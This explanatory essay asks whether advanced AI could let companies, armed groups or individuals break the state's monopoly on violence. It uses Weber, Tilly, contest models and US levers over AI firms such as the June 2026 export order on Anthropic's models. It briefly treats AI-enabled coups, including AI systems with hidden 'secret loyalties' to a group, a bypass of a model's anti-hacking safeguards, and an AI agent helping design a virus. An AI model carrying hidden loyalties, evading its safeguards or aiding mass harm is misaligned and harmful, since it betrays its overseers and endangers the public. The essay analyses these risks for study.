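# Does Advanced AI Threaten the State's Monopoly on Violence? Rival Companies, Armed Groups and Individual Misuse

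## What the monopoly on violence is and the different ways it can fail

The monopoly on violence is a state's successful claim that only it may use force, or permit others to use it, within its territory. Political scientists commonly treat this as the feature that separates a state from every other organisation. The idea goes back to the French jurist Jean Bodin in 1576 and to *Leviathan* (1651), in which the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people submit to a sovereign in return for protection. Scholars still quote the wording of the German sociologist Max Weber.

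Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) matters to the state's monopoly on violence because private companies build the most capable systems and then sell them, or give them away, to almost anyone. A private actor, most plausibly an AI company, might become so strong that its government could no longer make it obey. AI might also give a few people the means to kill a great many. These dangers are distinct because a state can suffer a terrible attack without facing any rival, and it could lose its supremacy to a company that never hurts anyone.

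A frontier AI company, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, trains models at or near the limit of what current AI can do. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps, whereas a simple chatbot only answers questions. An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its parameters (the numbers that training produces), so anyone with enough computing power can run and alter it.

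### Weber's definition, piece by piece

Weber (1919), in *Politics as a Vocation*, defined the state as the community that succeeds in claiming "the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force within a given territory". He was speaking to students in Munich in January 1919, while armed factions fought over who would govern Germany. He defined the state by its characteristic means because he thought that no list of purposes could define it. He also said that force is neither the normal nor the only instrument of states.

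The claim in the definition is about who has the right to use force. According to Weber, other institutions and individuals have that right only as far as the state allows it.

Weber's definition also requires the claim to succeed. Anyone can make it, including a government in exile or a separatist movement with no soldiers. In the later *Economy and Society*, Weber tied success to a staff of officials who uphold the claim when they enforce the state's order. He wrote that an organisation is a state *insofar* as they manage this, which allows for partial success.

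Weber called force "legitimate" when the people ruled by it consider it legitimate, whether or not they are right. He named three grounds for this belief: long tradition, devotion to an extraordinary leader, and trust in legal rules.

Weber told his audience to note the territorial part of his definition. The state claims the monopoly only within its borders, and one can assess province by province, or even street by street, whether the claim succeeds.

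Weber also argued that to sustain such a claim, rulers need a loyal staff and control of the material goods that violence requires. In older political orders the staff often owned those goods, and the modern state grew as monarchs took them away. This part of the lecture is arguably more useful than the definition for thinking about AI. A government that relies on an AI system that a company owns, runs and can alter has moved some way back towards the older arrangement. A ruler with machines that fight and administer would also need fewer loyal people.

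### Legitimacy and capability

Thousands of people commit murder every year without the state ceasing to exist, because murderers do not claim the right to use force in the state's place. The police look for the killer, a court tries the case, and the neighbours expect both. Weber required the state's claim to a monopoly on legitimate force to succeed broadly, but he did not require perfect obedience.

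Private guards are also compatible with the state's monopoly on violence. A guard carries a weapon under a law or a licence, and if the guard shoots somebody, a court decides whether the shooting was lawful. A court likewise decides whether a householder who fights off a burglar acted lawfully. In both cases, the state permits the use of force and can withdraw that permission.

A real counterexample to the state's monopoly on violence has to come from a place where people didn't need the state's permission to use force, and history has many. In *Politics as a Vocation*, Weber recalls that many kinds of institutions, beginning with the kin group, once used physical force as a normal practice. Feudal lords waged private wars under accepted rules, and these wars did not break a monopoly on violence because nobody had one.

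Legitimacy concerns whose force people accept as rightful, while capability concerns what an actor can physically do and what others can physically do to stop it. Measurement projects treat these separately. Our World in Data's *Stateness Index* (2026), for example, which draws on ratings by the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, counts the extent of the state's monopoly on force and citizens' acceptance of the state as separate components.

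Capability and legitimacy usually support each other. Soldiers who believe in a government obey it, and taxpayers who believe in it pay for the soldiers. But an actor can have one without much of the other. An occupying army may have overwhelming force and almost no acceptance. A company could become able to resist its government without claiming a right to use force or wanting to rule. The government would then no longer meet Weber's definition, because its claim to a monopoly on force would not be successful, even though everyone still agreed that it ought to be in charge. Capability is therefore the better first test for AI companies. Legitimacy matters more when a contest depends on whether people will obey.

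*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* gives a modest reason to want the state's monopoly on violence to hold. When the monopoly works, violence comes from a few known sources, and ordinary people can mostly avoid it by learning those sources' rules. The essay concedes that the laws themselves may be bad. On this account, the monopoly carries a promise of protection, and a state can break that promise to some of its people without losing its supremacy.

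Not everyone accepts that a state needs the monopoly. *Rethinking the Nature of States and Political Violence* (2021), a review essay on recent arguments against standing armies and the police, concludes that we can conceive of states without it, but voices concern about simply abolishing those institutions. The essay may be right about what a state could be if its people agreed to live differently, but that offers little help to a government facing a private actor who has not agreed.

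### A matter of degree

A state can hold the monopoly on violence only partly, so researchers score how far it extends. The Bertelsmann ratings score how much of a country's territory the state's monopoly on force covers, from 1 to 10, according to the catalogue of QoG, a data collection at the University of Gothenburg. *Repression meets resistance* (Donner, Hartmann and Plate, 2026) reports that in the 2026 edition, which assesses 137 countries, the monopoly held steady in countries with unbroken democratic rule and grew slightly in autocracies. For example, Azerbaijan retook Nagorno-Karabakh, and Syria's new rulers absorbed militias into the national army. In Kyrgyzstan, the security services cracked down on organised crime and became better at repression in the same period.

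The Kyrgyz case suggests that these scores are a poor measure of wellbeing. A firmer monopoly can mean fewer gangs, a government that is harder to remove, or both. In countries that stayed autocratic, public services got markedly worse over the past decade.

A national score also hides what happens in particular neighbourhoods. The best evidence comes from Latin America, where the polling organisation Latinobarómetro added two questions to its 2020 survey of 1,000 to 1,200 people in each of 18 countries. Interviewers first asked whether there was organised crime, or armed groups, drug groups or gangs, "in your municipality or neighborhood". People who said yes then heard a list of roles such groups might play: controlling robberies and improving security, imposing order, extorting people or businesses, using violence, or something else.

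*Criminal Governance in Latin America* (2025), by a team that includes the political scientist Benjamin Lessing, counts respondents as living with criminal governance if they picked either of the two order-keeping roles. Across the 18 countries, 14% did so, with national figures from 5% to 26%. That amounts to 77–101 million people, or 67–90 million when the samples are reweighted to match census data more closely. Between 52% and 58% of Latin Americans live near criminal groups, so most people with a gang in their area did not report that it keeps order.

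The numbers have real weaknesses, and the researchers list them:

- The question captures people who live *with* gang rule in their area, which is looser than living *under* it.
- "Municipality or neighborhood" is ambiguous. Someone in a quiet district might have answered for the whole city, though the pattern of answers suggests that most people meant their own surroundings.
- Intensity does not register. A person near one corner where a small gang forbids robbery counts the same as a person in a shantytown that a heavily armed gang runs.
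- In Central America and the Dominican Republic no respondent chose more than one role, probably because they thought they could not, which may have hidden a good deal of criminal governance.

Most of the likely errors make the estimate too low. Strong gangs can frighten respondents into silence or keep interviewers out. A 2023 Colombian poll, which asked specifically about the respondent's neighbourhood, found 15% living with comparable gang activities, against 9% for Colombia in the 2020 survey. In the 2023 poll, 14% said they have to submit to a criminal group's rules. The regional total is therefore rough and six years old, but probably not too high.

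In the survey, places with criminal groups were more likely to have groups that govern if they had more police stations and military bases per head, although one might expect gangs to govern where the state is absent. This correlation could have many causes, but *Gang Rule*, a study of Medellín in Colombia by Lessing, Blattman and colleagues, comes closer to identifying one. It uses a 1987 redrawing of the city's internal borders, which left some blocks closer to state security forces and others further away for three decades. Gangs in the closer blocks came to govern more, mainly where potential drug profits were highest. Gang leaders told the researchers that they rule to protect those profits from the police, since an orderly and loyal neighbourhood brings fewer seizures and arrests.

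These gangs do not want to overthrow the government. State forces can usually enter their areas at will, though not always peacefully, and the researchers call this a "duopoly of violence". Tens of millions of people can therefore live under an incomplete monopoly, in states that are in no danger of losing to a rival. Any claim that AI will "end" the monopoly has to start from the fact that it was never complete.

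### Five cases

What AI could change depends on what a particular actor has to achieve. The table sorts the actors by that test.

| Actor | What it must achieve | What breaks |
|---|---|---|
| AI company as a rival power | Defeat the government, or refuse its orders and survive | The monopoly, throughout the territory |
| Insiders who capture the state's forces | Take control of the means of force that the state already has | Lawful control; the monopoly passes to new hands |
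| Armed group | Hold ground against the state, or keep contesting it | The monopoly, in that area |
| Small group | Kill many people before anyone stops it | The promise of protection |
| Individual | Harm a few people | The promise of protection, for the victims |

In every row, people direct the AI. An AI system that used force for its own ends, against the wishes of everyone who built or ran it, would be a separate problem with different causes and remedies.

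A company becomes a rival power, even without conquering anything, if the government uses every means it has to enforce an order against it and fails. A company that declines a military contract or wins a lawsuit against the government falls far short of this, because it relies on the state's own courts to protect it and obeys when they rule against it. *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, an essay on the economics blog Noahpinion, argues that if a private militia can defeat the state, the state can no longer make laws or keep the public safe. The technology analyst Ben Thompson, whom Gruber (2026) quotes, argues that a state would sooner destroy a company that became a rival power than tolerate it.

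Weber's definition is hard to apply when insiders seize power. After a successful coup there may still be one army, one police force and one source of permission to use them, so the monopoly is intact if supremacy is the only test. But the coup has removed the legal basis of command, along with whatever protected citizens from the people now in charge. Donner and colleagues record that the military coup in Niger led to an abrupt suspension of the separation of powers. The Fragile States Index, which ranks countries by their risk of breakdown, does count such a coup as a problem with the monopoly, and the first item on its checklist for the monopoly is whether the military is under civilian control. Either reading is defensible. The difference hardly matters to citizens, who may be in more danger from a monopoly that insiders have captured than from one that is incomplete.

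Coups and dictatorships have always needed many people to cooperate, including the loyal staff Weber described, and AI could reduce that need. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how a head of state could push for military AI systems that put his or her commands above the law, and how AI workers could replace strikers who would otherwise stall the new rulers. It also raises the possibility of secret loyalties, meaning hidden dispositions in an AI system to serve a particular person or group. In these scenarios, the actors would use the state's army rather than raise their own.

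An armed group breaks the monopoly directly, but only where it operates. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which negotiates with such groups to reach civilians, estimates that 74 million people live under a group's full control and 130 million in contested areas, where a group is trying to replace the state's authority by violence (*204 million people live in areas controlled or contested by armed groups*, 2025). The total of 204 million was 30 million higher than in 2021 but lower than the 210 million that the ICRC's adviser on armed groups had given a year earlier (Bamber-Zryd, *ICRC engagement with armed groups in 2024*, 2024), so it has not risen steadily. To hold territory, a group must keep and feed people there who collect money and settle disputes. Cheap drones, which some of these groups now use against soldiers and police, may help them keep the state out, but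 do not replace those people.

The most useful example of a small group that kills many people is the private owner of a single nuclear bomb. Noahpinion argues that the owner could not defeat the whole American military but would have local superiority, because the military could not stop the owner from destroying a chosen city. After the explosion, the barracks, courts and tax offices everywhere else would still work, and the state would turn all of them against the bomber, who could not police a street or collect a tax even in the ruins.

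Threatening to use the bomb would achieve more than using it. An owner in hiding might extract a ransom or stop a government from taking a particular action. But one bomb can back only one threat, and carrying out that threat would use up the bomb. To give lasting orders, the owner would need more bombs, somewhere to keep them that the military could not reach, and probably an organisation to guard them. By then, the owner would be well on the way to becoming a rival power. Noahpinion treats the private bomb as a threat to the monopoly and a reason for states to forbid it. Superior destructive power does not replace a government unless it brings control, but banning private bombs makes sense whether or not they threaten the monopoly.

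AI could give a small group the power to kill many people without giving it much ability to govern. The same essay describes an angry teenager who gets an AI agent to design a lethal virus and have a laboratory make it. The virus could kill more people than any nuclear weapon, but the teenager would not govern anyone. A state that let this happen would have failed to protect its people, which is why Hobbes thought they obey it, but it would not have gained a rival.

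An individual who uses AI to harm a few people challenges the state's monopoly on violence in the same way as an ordinary murderer. The state has failed to protect the victims, but its claim to that monopoly still holds because it can find and punish the attacker.

In extreme cases, a state that fails to protect people from violence can also lose its monopoly on it. If individual attacks became so common that the police stopped responding, people would hire protectors, and some protectors would start to set rules, much as the gangs of Medellín do. A single attack could also kill so many people that the government stopped functioning. Noahpinion supposes that a hundred engineered viruses, released together, could bring down civilisation. The attackers would have ended the state's monopoly without taking it over, leaving survivors with armed factions seizing what they could, or with nobody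 in charge.

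## How money, numbers and weapon cost decide a contest of force

Until the seventeenth century, many European kings were just the strongest of several people with armies. Great nobles had their own castles and soldiers, and a king who wanted to fight a war had to ask them to bring their men. Rulers escaped this dependence largely because they could raise more money than anyone else, which they spent on larger armies and on weapons that others could not afford. A private actor that wanted to use AI to rival the state would have to overcome the same advantages.

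### How states outgrew their rivals

The American sociologist Charles Tilly (1985), in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, likened rulers to racketeers who sell protection against dangers they partly create. In his account, a lord who wanted to beat his neighbours took men, food and weapons from the people under his control. To do so every year, he needed tax collectors, accountants and courts. Those officials, and the army they paid for, enabled him to disarm the lesser lords on his own land, which left more for him to tax and made the next war easier to pay for. Hardly anyone involved meant to build a state. Tilly admits that the essay offers a few illustrations and no real evidence, so it is best read as a proposed mechanism.

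European monarchs took generations to disarm their nobles. In England, the Tudors broke up the nobles' bands of armed retainers and razed their fortresses. In France, Louis XIII and his minister Cardinal Richelieu began destroying rebel lords' castles in the 1620s. Richelieu declared a royal monopoly of force, but the crown took another half-century to achieve it. By the later eighteenth century, most European monarchs had permanent professional armies far stronger than any other armed organisation in their territories.

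Frederic Lane, a historian of Venice whose work Tilly uses, argued that violence has large economies of scale and that competition between protectors raises its cost. In Tilly's example, a prince spends 50 million pounds to hold off foreign enemies and control his subjects, collects 75 million in taxes, and has 25 million left over. A rival lord on the same land would reduce that surplus because the two would have to guard against each other.

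Rulers with a dependable tax base could also borrow against it. French royal debt grew from a loan of 200,000 francs in 1522 to about 3 billion francs in 1715, equal to eighteen years of royal revenue. Most of it paid for wars. Land and population mattered less than the money a ruler could get out of them. The Dutch Republic was small, but trade made it rich and easy to tax, and for a time it was one of Europe's greatest powers.

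### Orwell's rule about cheap and costly weapons

In October 1945, two months after the bombing of Hiroshima, George Orwell argued in *You and the Atom Bomb* that despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that "the common people have a chance" when it is cheap and simple. He thought tanks, battleships and bombers favored despotism, while muskets, rifles, longbows and hand grenades favored democracy. He expected exceptions to this rule, and added that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it".

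Castles fit the rule badly. They were expensive, but nobles could afford them and used them to resist their kings. Cannon seem to fit better. The economic historian Richard Bean argued that fifteenth-century artillery made small forts vulnerable and so gave the advantage to rulers with large standing armies. Tilly rejects this because armies took up artillery sieges of fortified cities only in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Engineers soon responded to cannon with a new kind of fortress, the *trace italienne*, and Tilly grants that these fortresses cost so much that they favoured states with more revenue. So cost did help richer states, though partly through the cost of fortresses rather than cannon.

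Orwell's favourite example, the rifle, is weaker evidence than it seems that cheap weapons help people resist stronger powers. He credited the musket with making the American and French revolutions possible, and the rifle with letting Boers, Ethiopians and Moroccans resist richer powers. But on Tilly's account, kings finally became better armed than everyone else in their own countries during the age of the musket. Muskets were cheap for kings too, and a king could buy far more of them than his subjects could. Cheap weapons may have helped ordinary people indirectly. Mass armies needed many men and a great deal of tax, and Tilly argues that rulers conceded rights and representative assemblies when people resisted these demands, so those people gained freedom under the state without becoming able to defeat it.

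Orwell's forecast about nuclear weapons was partly right. He reasoned that only three or four countries could manage the industrial effort of building them, and that those countries would probably agree tacitly never to bomb one another. Eighty years later, nine states have nuclear weapons and no private actor does. But the weapons cost less than he thought. Pakistan has them, and it spent only $11.9 billion on its entire military in 2025 (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute [SIPRI], 2026).

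Orwell also feared, wrongly, that the bomb would leave subject peoples with no power to revolt. Most British and French colonies became independent after 1945, many when their rulers already had the bomb. The Los Angeles Times noted in *Orwell's 5 greatest essays* (2013) that he did not ask what would happen if a nuclear super-state collapsed. The Soviet Union still had its arsenal when it collapsed in 1991, but a government can hardly use a nuclear weapon to hold down its own cities.

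Orwell thought the urgent question about the atomic bomb was how difficult it was to manufacture. Training a frontier AI model takes an enormous industrial effort, which by his reasoning should strengthen the few organisations able to do it. But copying a finished model costs almost nothing, so once a developer publishes the parameters, the model is more like a rifle, which many people can obtain.

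### A formula for unequal contests

Economists describe such struggles with a contest success function, which turns each side's effort into its chance of winning. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya list tournaments, lobbying, armed conflict and sports among its uses. The most popular version comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, who devised it for lobbying. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, discussed how well it suits war. With a term added for how well each side uses its money, it reads:

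**p = (eR)^m / ((eR)^m + S^m)**

- *p* is the private side's chance of winning.
- *R* is the private side's budget and *S* is the state's, in the same currency.
- *e* is the private side's relative effectiveness, meaning how much fighting power it gets from a dollar compared with the state. If *e* is 1, a dollar buys both sides the same.
- *m* measures how decisive an advantage is. At *m* = 1, a side with twice the effective budget has 2-to-1 odds of winning. At *m* = 2 the odds are 4 to 1, and as *m* grows very large the stronger side becomes certain to win.

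Suppose the private side has a budget of 50 and the state has 1,000, with *e* = 1. At *m* = 1, the private side's chance of winning is 50/1,050, or about 4.8%. At *m* = 2, it is 2,500/1,002,500, or about 0.25%. The table shows how these chances change as the private side becomes more effective and both budgets stay the same.

| Relative effectiveness (*e*) | Chance at *m* = 1 | Chance at *m* = 2 |
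|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | 0.25% |
| 2 | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 20% | 5.9% |
| 20 | 50% | 50% |
| 40 | 67% | 80% |

The private side has to be twenty times as effective to reach even odds, whatever the value of *m*. More decisive fighting lowers the private side's odds below that threshold and raises them above it.

Nobody has measured *m* for a fight between a company and a government, so these percentages are illustrations. Hirshleifer (2000), in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict*, calls *m* the decisiveness parameter and argues that one power tends to become dominant unless *m* is fairly low, because each success makes the next more likely, as in Tilly's loop.

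The English engineer Frederick Lanchester, who modelled attrition in battle during the First World War, reached a harsher result. In his model, every unit can aim at any enemy unit, and each side loses units at a rate proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it. A force's strength is then the effectiveness of each unit times the square of the number of units. The number is squared because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. A side outnumbered twenty to one therefore needs units 20 × 20 = 400 times as effective to fight to a draw.

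The square law assumes that every unit can join the fight. Lanchester's linear law covers hand-to-hand fighting and fire aimed at an area rather than at particular targets. Under it, a force outnumbered twenty to one needs twenty times the effectiveness to match its opponent. Some analysts use an exponent of 1.5, between those of the two laws, which raises the requirement to about 89 times. Neither law works for nuclear weapons or for an army that fights only in parts, and the ratio of forces has been a poor guide to who wins real battles.

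The formula for *p* required an advantage of 20 and the square law requires 400 because *e* measures fighting power per dollar, while Lanchester's figure measures killing power per unit. Under the square law, a side with a twentieth of its enemy's money can match it if its weapons are just as good and cost a twentieth as much, because it can then buy equal numbers. If its weapons cost the same as the enemy's, each needs 400 times the killing power.

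### The Pentagon and Anthropic

SIPRI puts American military spending in 2025 at $954 billion. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Four such quarters would bring in $68 billion, about a fourteenth of the American figure and roughly what France, the ninth-largest military spender, spent in 2025. If Anthropic could turn all of that revenue into force as efficiently as the Pentagon does, its chance of winning under the formula would be 6.7% at *m* = 1 and 0.5% at *m* = 2. Under the square law, its units would have to be nearly 200 times as effective as American units to match the American force.

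The real gap is far wider, because Anthropic could not spend all its revenue on fighting. The Financial Express reported in *Anthropic revised S-1* that the company had an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter. AP puts its computing and infrastructure bills for the next twelve months at $70 billion, more than a year's revenue at the current rate. It has about 5,300 employees and no soldiers. The United States spent its $954 billion in a single year, on a military that already had ships, aircraft and bases built up over decades.

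Revenue alone is a poor measure of military strength. Switzerland spent $7.6 billion on its military, and at *m* = 1 the formula would use Anthropic's revenue to give it a 90% chance of beating the Swiss army, which is absurd.

Both budgets may change quickly. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* would provide nearly $1.1 trillion for the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. The Trump administration wants about $1.45 trillion, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*, but Congress has not agreed on a total. Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* reports that $350 billion of the administration's request, which needs a separate bill, seems to have hit a dead end.

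Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter. Seven more quarters at that pace would take its annualized revenue past $954 billion, but extrapolations like this usually fail early. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that growth has already slowed.

In computing, however, the comparison favors private companies. The administration's request includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, but that part of the request has stalled. Anthropic alone owes $70 billion for computing and infrastructure over the next year, and its total commitments of $895 billion come close to a year of American military spending. The government also buys computing in other ways, so these figures don't capture its full capacity. Still, if a private actor out-invests the American state in anything that matters for force, it will probably be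 computing.

### Where AI enters

AI can lower the cost of a weapon. Software that steers a cheap drone to its target can replace some of the expensive hardware and training that accuracy used to require, and copying the software costs almost nothing. SIPRI describes Russia buying large volumes of cheaper weapons for its war in Ukraine, with drones partly making up for lost aircraft and armoured vehicles. Under the square law, cheaper weapons are the most promising route for a poor fighter. But the state can buy them too. The administration's request includes $53.6 billion to expand drone production, nearly a year of Anthropic's revenue, and the Senate bill funds low-cost cruise missiles.

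AI can also reduce the number of people a force needs. Pay and benefits for service members and their families take $202.9 billion of the Senate bill, nearly a fifth of it. For a private actor, recruiting fighters in secret and keeping them from talking is a bigger problem than paying them. If machines did the fighting, a company with a few thousand employees could in principle buy force without recruiting fighters. AI may therefore help a rich private actor more than a government that already has volunteers. It would also weaken the bargain Tilly describes, since a ruler who needs fewer soldiers has less reason to make concessions to the people who used to supply them.

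The quality of planning affects *e* most directly. Better targeting, supply and deception make each dollar more effective, and an AI system that planned much better than any human staff could be worth more than a large arsenal. This effect is also the hardest to estimate, because budgets don't list planning quality as a separate item.

If both sides can buy the same AI, however, *e* stays near 1. If AI makes every dollar ten times as useful to both, the tens cancel in the formula, and the private side with a twentieth of the budget stays at 4.8%. To change the result, a private actor needs AI that the state cannot get, or a lead long enough to use before the state catches up. The lead must also be large, because doubling the private actor's effectiveness would help little against a budget twenty times its own. A company that keeps its best model for itself could have such a lead, and its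 size would depend on how fast AI research speeds itself up.

This may still overstate the weaker side's chances. Hirshleifer offers a second version of the formula, based on the difference between the two sides' efforts rather than their ratio, which he thinks suits conflicts with hiding places, poor information and tired victors. In that version, an improvement shared by both sides widens the gap between them. If AI doubled the value of everyone's money, a private side that started with a 5% chance of winning would fall to about 0.3%. It is unclear which version is more accurate. The economist Christian Ewerhart notes that in accounts of military practice, each extra soldier adds more than the last until the two sides are equal, a pattern the ratio version does not reproduce.

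### When both sides invest more

The ratio formula implies that nothing changes if both sides double their spending. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows that this is often false. The offence–defence balance is the cost of attacking relative to the cost of stopping the attack. In the paper's models of ground invasions and hacking, increasing investment on both sides favours the attacker at first and the defender later.

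In a simple example of the hacking model, a program has ten unknown flaws. Attacker and defender search independently and with equal effort, and the attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. If each finds one flaw, the attacker can expect 0.9 usable flaws, because there is a one in ten chance that both found the same one. If each finds five, the attacker can expect 2.5. If each finds nine, the expected number falls back to 0.9, and if the defender finds all ten, it is zero.

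Invasions work similarly. When both sides have few troops, the attacker can break through by massing at one thinly held point. As both armies grow, the defender eventually has enough troops to hold the entire front in strength. The attacker then can't break through anywhere, because attacking any given point is harder than defending it.

The pattern holds only if the defender can cover everything. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence can, because interceptors miss and too many of them get in each other's way. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping its missile, an average of two missiles get through from a salvo of ten and twenty from a salvo of a hundred. Drone swarms might favour either side. Defending drones can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn, so a defender might be able to fill the air around a target with them, but Garfinkel and Dafoe call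 this far from certain.

AI makes both drones and the search for software flaws cheaper, so attackers and defenders can both operate on a larger scale. Attackers will probably gain for a while. Defenders should gain later wherever they can protect every point of attack, and sooner if both sides' AI tools tend to find the same flaws.

Even a state with far more money than its attackers will not close every gap in its defences. If a program has 1,000 flaws and the defender finds 500, an attacker who finds only 25 will still have about a dozen to use. The state is also sometimes the attacker, as when it tries to enforce an order against a private actor that has the means to resist. A technology that favours defence then helps the private actor, just as a strong castle helped a lord who only had to outlast the king's siege.

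### What the formulas leave out

Most disputes end when the weaker side gives in, but all of these models assume that the sides fight until one has won. Hirshleifer uses the version of the formula based on differences to work through a contest over a prize worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The side that values the prize less spends nothing on fighting and keeps about 7% of it. A company whose owners mainly want to keep making money would probably do the same, long before the number of drones on each side mattered.

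Willingness to accept losses can also favour the weaker side. The French withdrew from the First Indochina War even though the Viet Minh, who fought for Vietnam's independence, lost about three fighters for each one lost on the French side.

The formula also leaves out legitimacy. Tilly, following the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, defines it as the probability that other authorities will act to confirm a given authority's decisions. If a company openly defied the American government, banks, judges, state governors and foreign governments would have to decide whose orders to recognise. Most would have strong reasons to choose the government, and their support would give it strength that its military budget doesn't measure.

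Surprise matters because an attack meets only the forces already in place, and budgets take years to become weapons. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies misled Germany about where they would come ashore. German troops had to spread out over many possible sites, and the Allies outnumbered them where they landed. An attacker with a small budget and very good information about where the state is weak could do better than a comparison of annual spending suggests, at least on the first day, but holding on afterwards takes the resources that budgets measure.

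Finally, *p* is the chance of winning, but an attacker who only wants to destroy, such as the owner of a single nuclear bomb, does not need to win. The state's larger budget protects it less against such attackers, and their number matters more, because one success among many attempts may be enough.

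## The physical and legal levers a government holds over an AI company

A government that wanted to stop a company would try much cheaper measures before using military force, and a comparison of budgets leaves those measures out. A lever is any physical, legal or financial means of compelling a company. The American government has many levers over frontier AI companies because they keep their staff, money and most of their computers in the United States. The table gives the main ones as of early December 2026. The speeds are rough guesses, except for the export order, which the government has tried.

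| Lever | What the company loses | Likely speed | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering a data centre or cutting its power | Its computers | Hours, once a court agrees | Ordinary warrants and court orders |
| Chip export controls | New chips for use abroad | Months to years | In force, and wider since 19 November |
| Export order on a model | Foreign users, and in practice all users | Hours | Used in June, then withdrawn; legal basis in dispute |
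| Emergency economic powers | Foreign payments, deals and assets | A day | In force, with exceptions |
| Bank restrictions | The means to pay staff and suppliers | Days | Mostly rest on the emergency economic powers |
| Defense Production Act | The choice of whom to serve first | Days to weeks | Due to lapse on 11 December |
| Arrest | Its leaders | Hours | Available with evidence of a crime |
| Procurement | Government contracts | Weeks | Available, but companies can sue |

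### Buildings, power and chips

A frontier model runs on many thousands of specialised chips, in buildings too large to hide. Police with a warrant can enter these buildings, and an engineer can disconnect them from the grid. In *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, Singh and Reuel (2025) count control over electricity, cloud computing and chips among the most powerful restrictions a state can place on an AI company, and think the threat of a power cut might be enough. But they are writing about state-owned grids. In the United States, private utilities supply most customers, so officials would have to compel a utility to cut the power, and their authority to do that is less clear.

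Cutting power to a data center stops everything running there once the backup generators run out, including other customers' work. Frontier AI companies get much of their computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also serve banks, hospitals and the government. Officials would do less damage by telling the cloud provider to close the AI company's account.

Chip controls work slowly, because a company that can't buy new chips still has its old ones and falls behind only as its competitors buy better ones. But American officials claim authority over chips long after they leave the country. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that supplies more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China and certain other countries. The limit, roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips,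 is tiny by the standards of a frontier company. Chips already in a foreign data centre can also come under the rule if their use changes, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule is aimed at Chinese customers and would not stop an American company from running its own data centre in Norway.

### The export order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department forbidding it to give foreign nationals, including its own staff, access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a licence. The company had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

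The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, which puts Anthropic's valuation at the time above $900 billion. The government apparently acted because someone had found a way round Fable's safeguards against use for hacking. Anthropic obeyed, though its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the method had exposed only minor flaws, which other companies' models could find too.

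The Commerce Department had often used such letters to block chip sales to China, but Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls their extension to AI models unprecedented. The legal basis was thin. Export law covers the "release" of technology to a foreigner, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user who types a question and gets an answer never sees the model's parameters or code. The department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Its letter also cited a regulation about military-intelligence users in particular countries but applied it to every foreigner. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order.

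A week later the department withdrew the controls. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes the withdrawal letter, which records Anthropic's agreement to look for security risks, work with the government on the release of future models and report malicious activity. Ten days before the original order, President Trump had set up a voluntary scheme for vetting new models, as Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns* reports. Eighteen days of pressure led Anthropic to accept terms close to those the scheme had made optional.

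So the lever is fast, and it worked on a very rich company that thought the government was wrong. But it would be much weaker against a company that rivaled the state. The order cut off customers and foreign staff but left Anthropic's American employees free to keep using both models. If a company became dangerous through its private use of AI, such an order could take away all its customers without stopping that use.

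### Money, priority orders and arrest

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a president who declares an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad can freeze property and block transactions in which a foreigner has an interest. Frontier companies have foreign investors, customers and suppliers, so an order could do them serious harm within a day. The act doesn't cover purely domestic dealings, and Congress has exempted "informational materials", which arguably include an AI model and its answers. In 2026 the act proved not to authorize President Trump's tariffs, but those were taxes, and the act is meant for blocking transactions.

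Banks make American sanctions much stronger. Every large international bank wants to do business in the United States, so few would handle a sanctioned company's money. A company that cannot pay its staff or its electricity bill will not last long, however good its AI is.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work. An AI company could lose control of part of its computing capacity this way, and its other customers would have to wait. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must first find that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government cannot otherwise get it without seriously disrupting the civilian market. A bill before Congress would also limit the power's use to declared emergencies and disasters.

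The act's main powers are also about to lapse. They were to end on 30 September 2026, but the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of the stopgap bill's text, moved that date to 11 December. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the stopgap law funds the government until the same day. Congress usually renews the act, but it let the powers lapse from October 1990 to August 1991, a gap that covered the whole Gulf War, and again in October and November 2025, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense.

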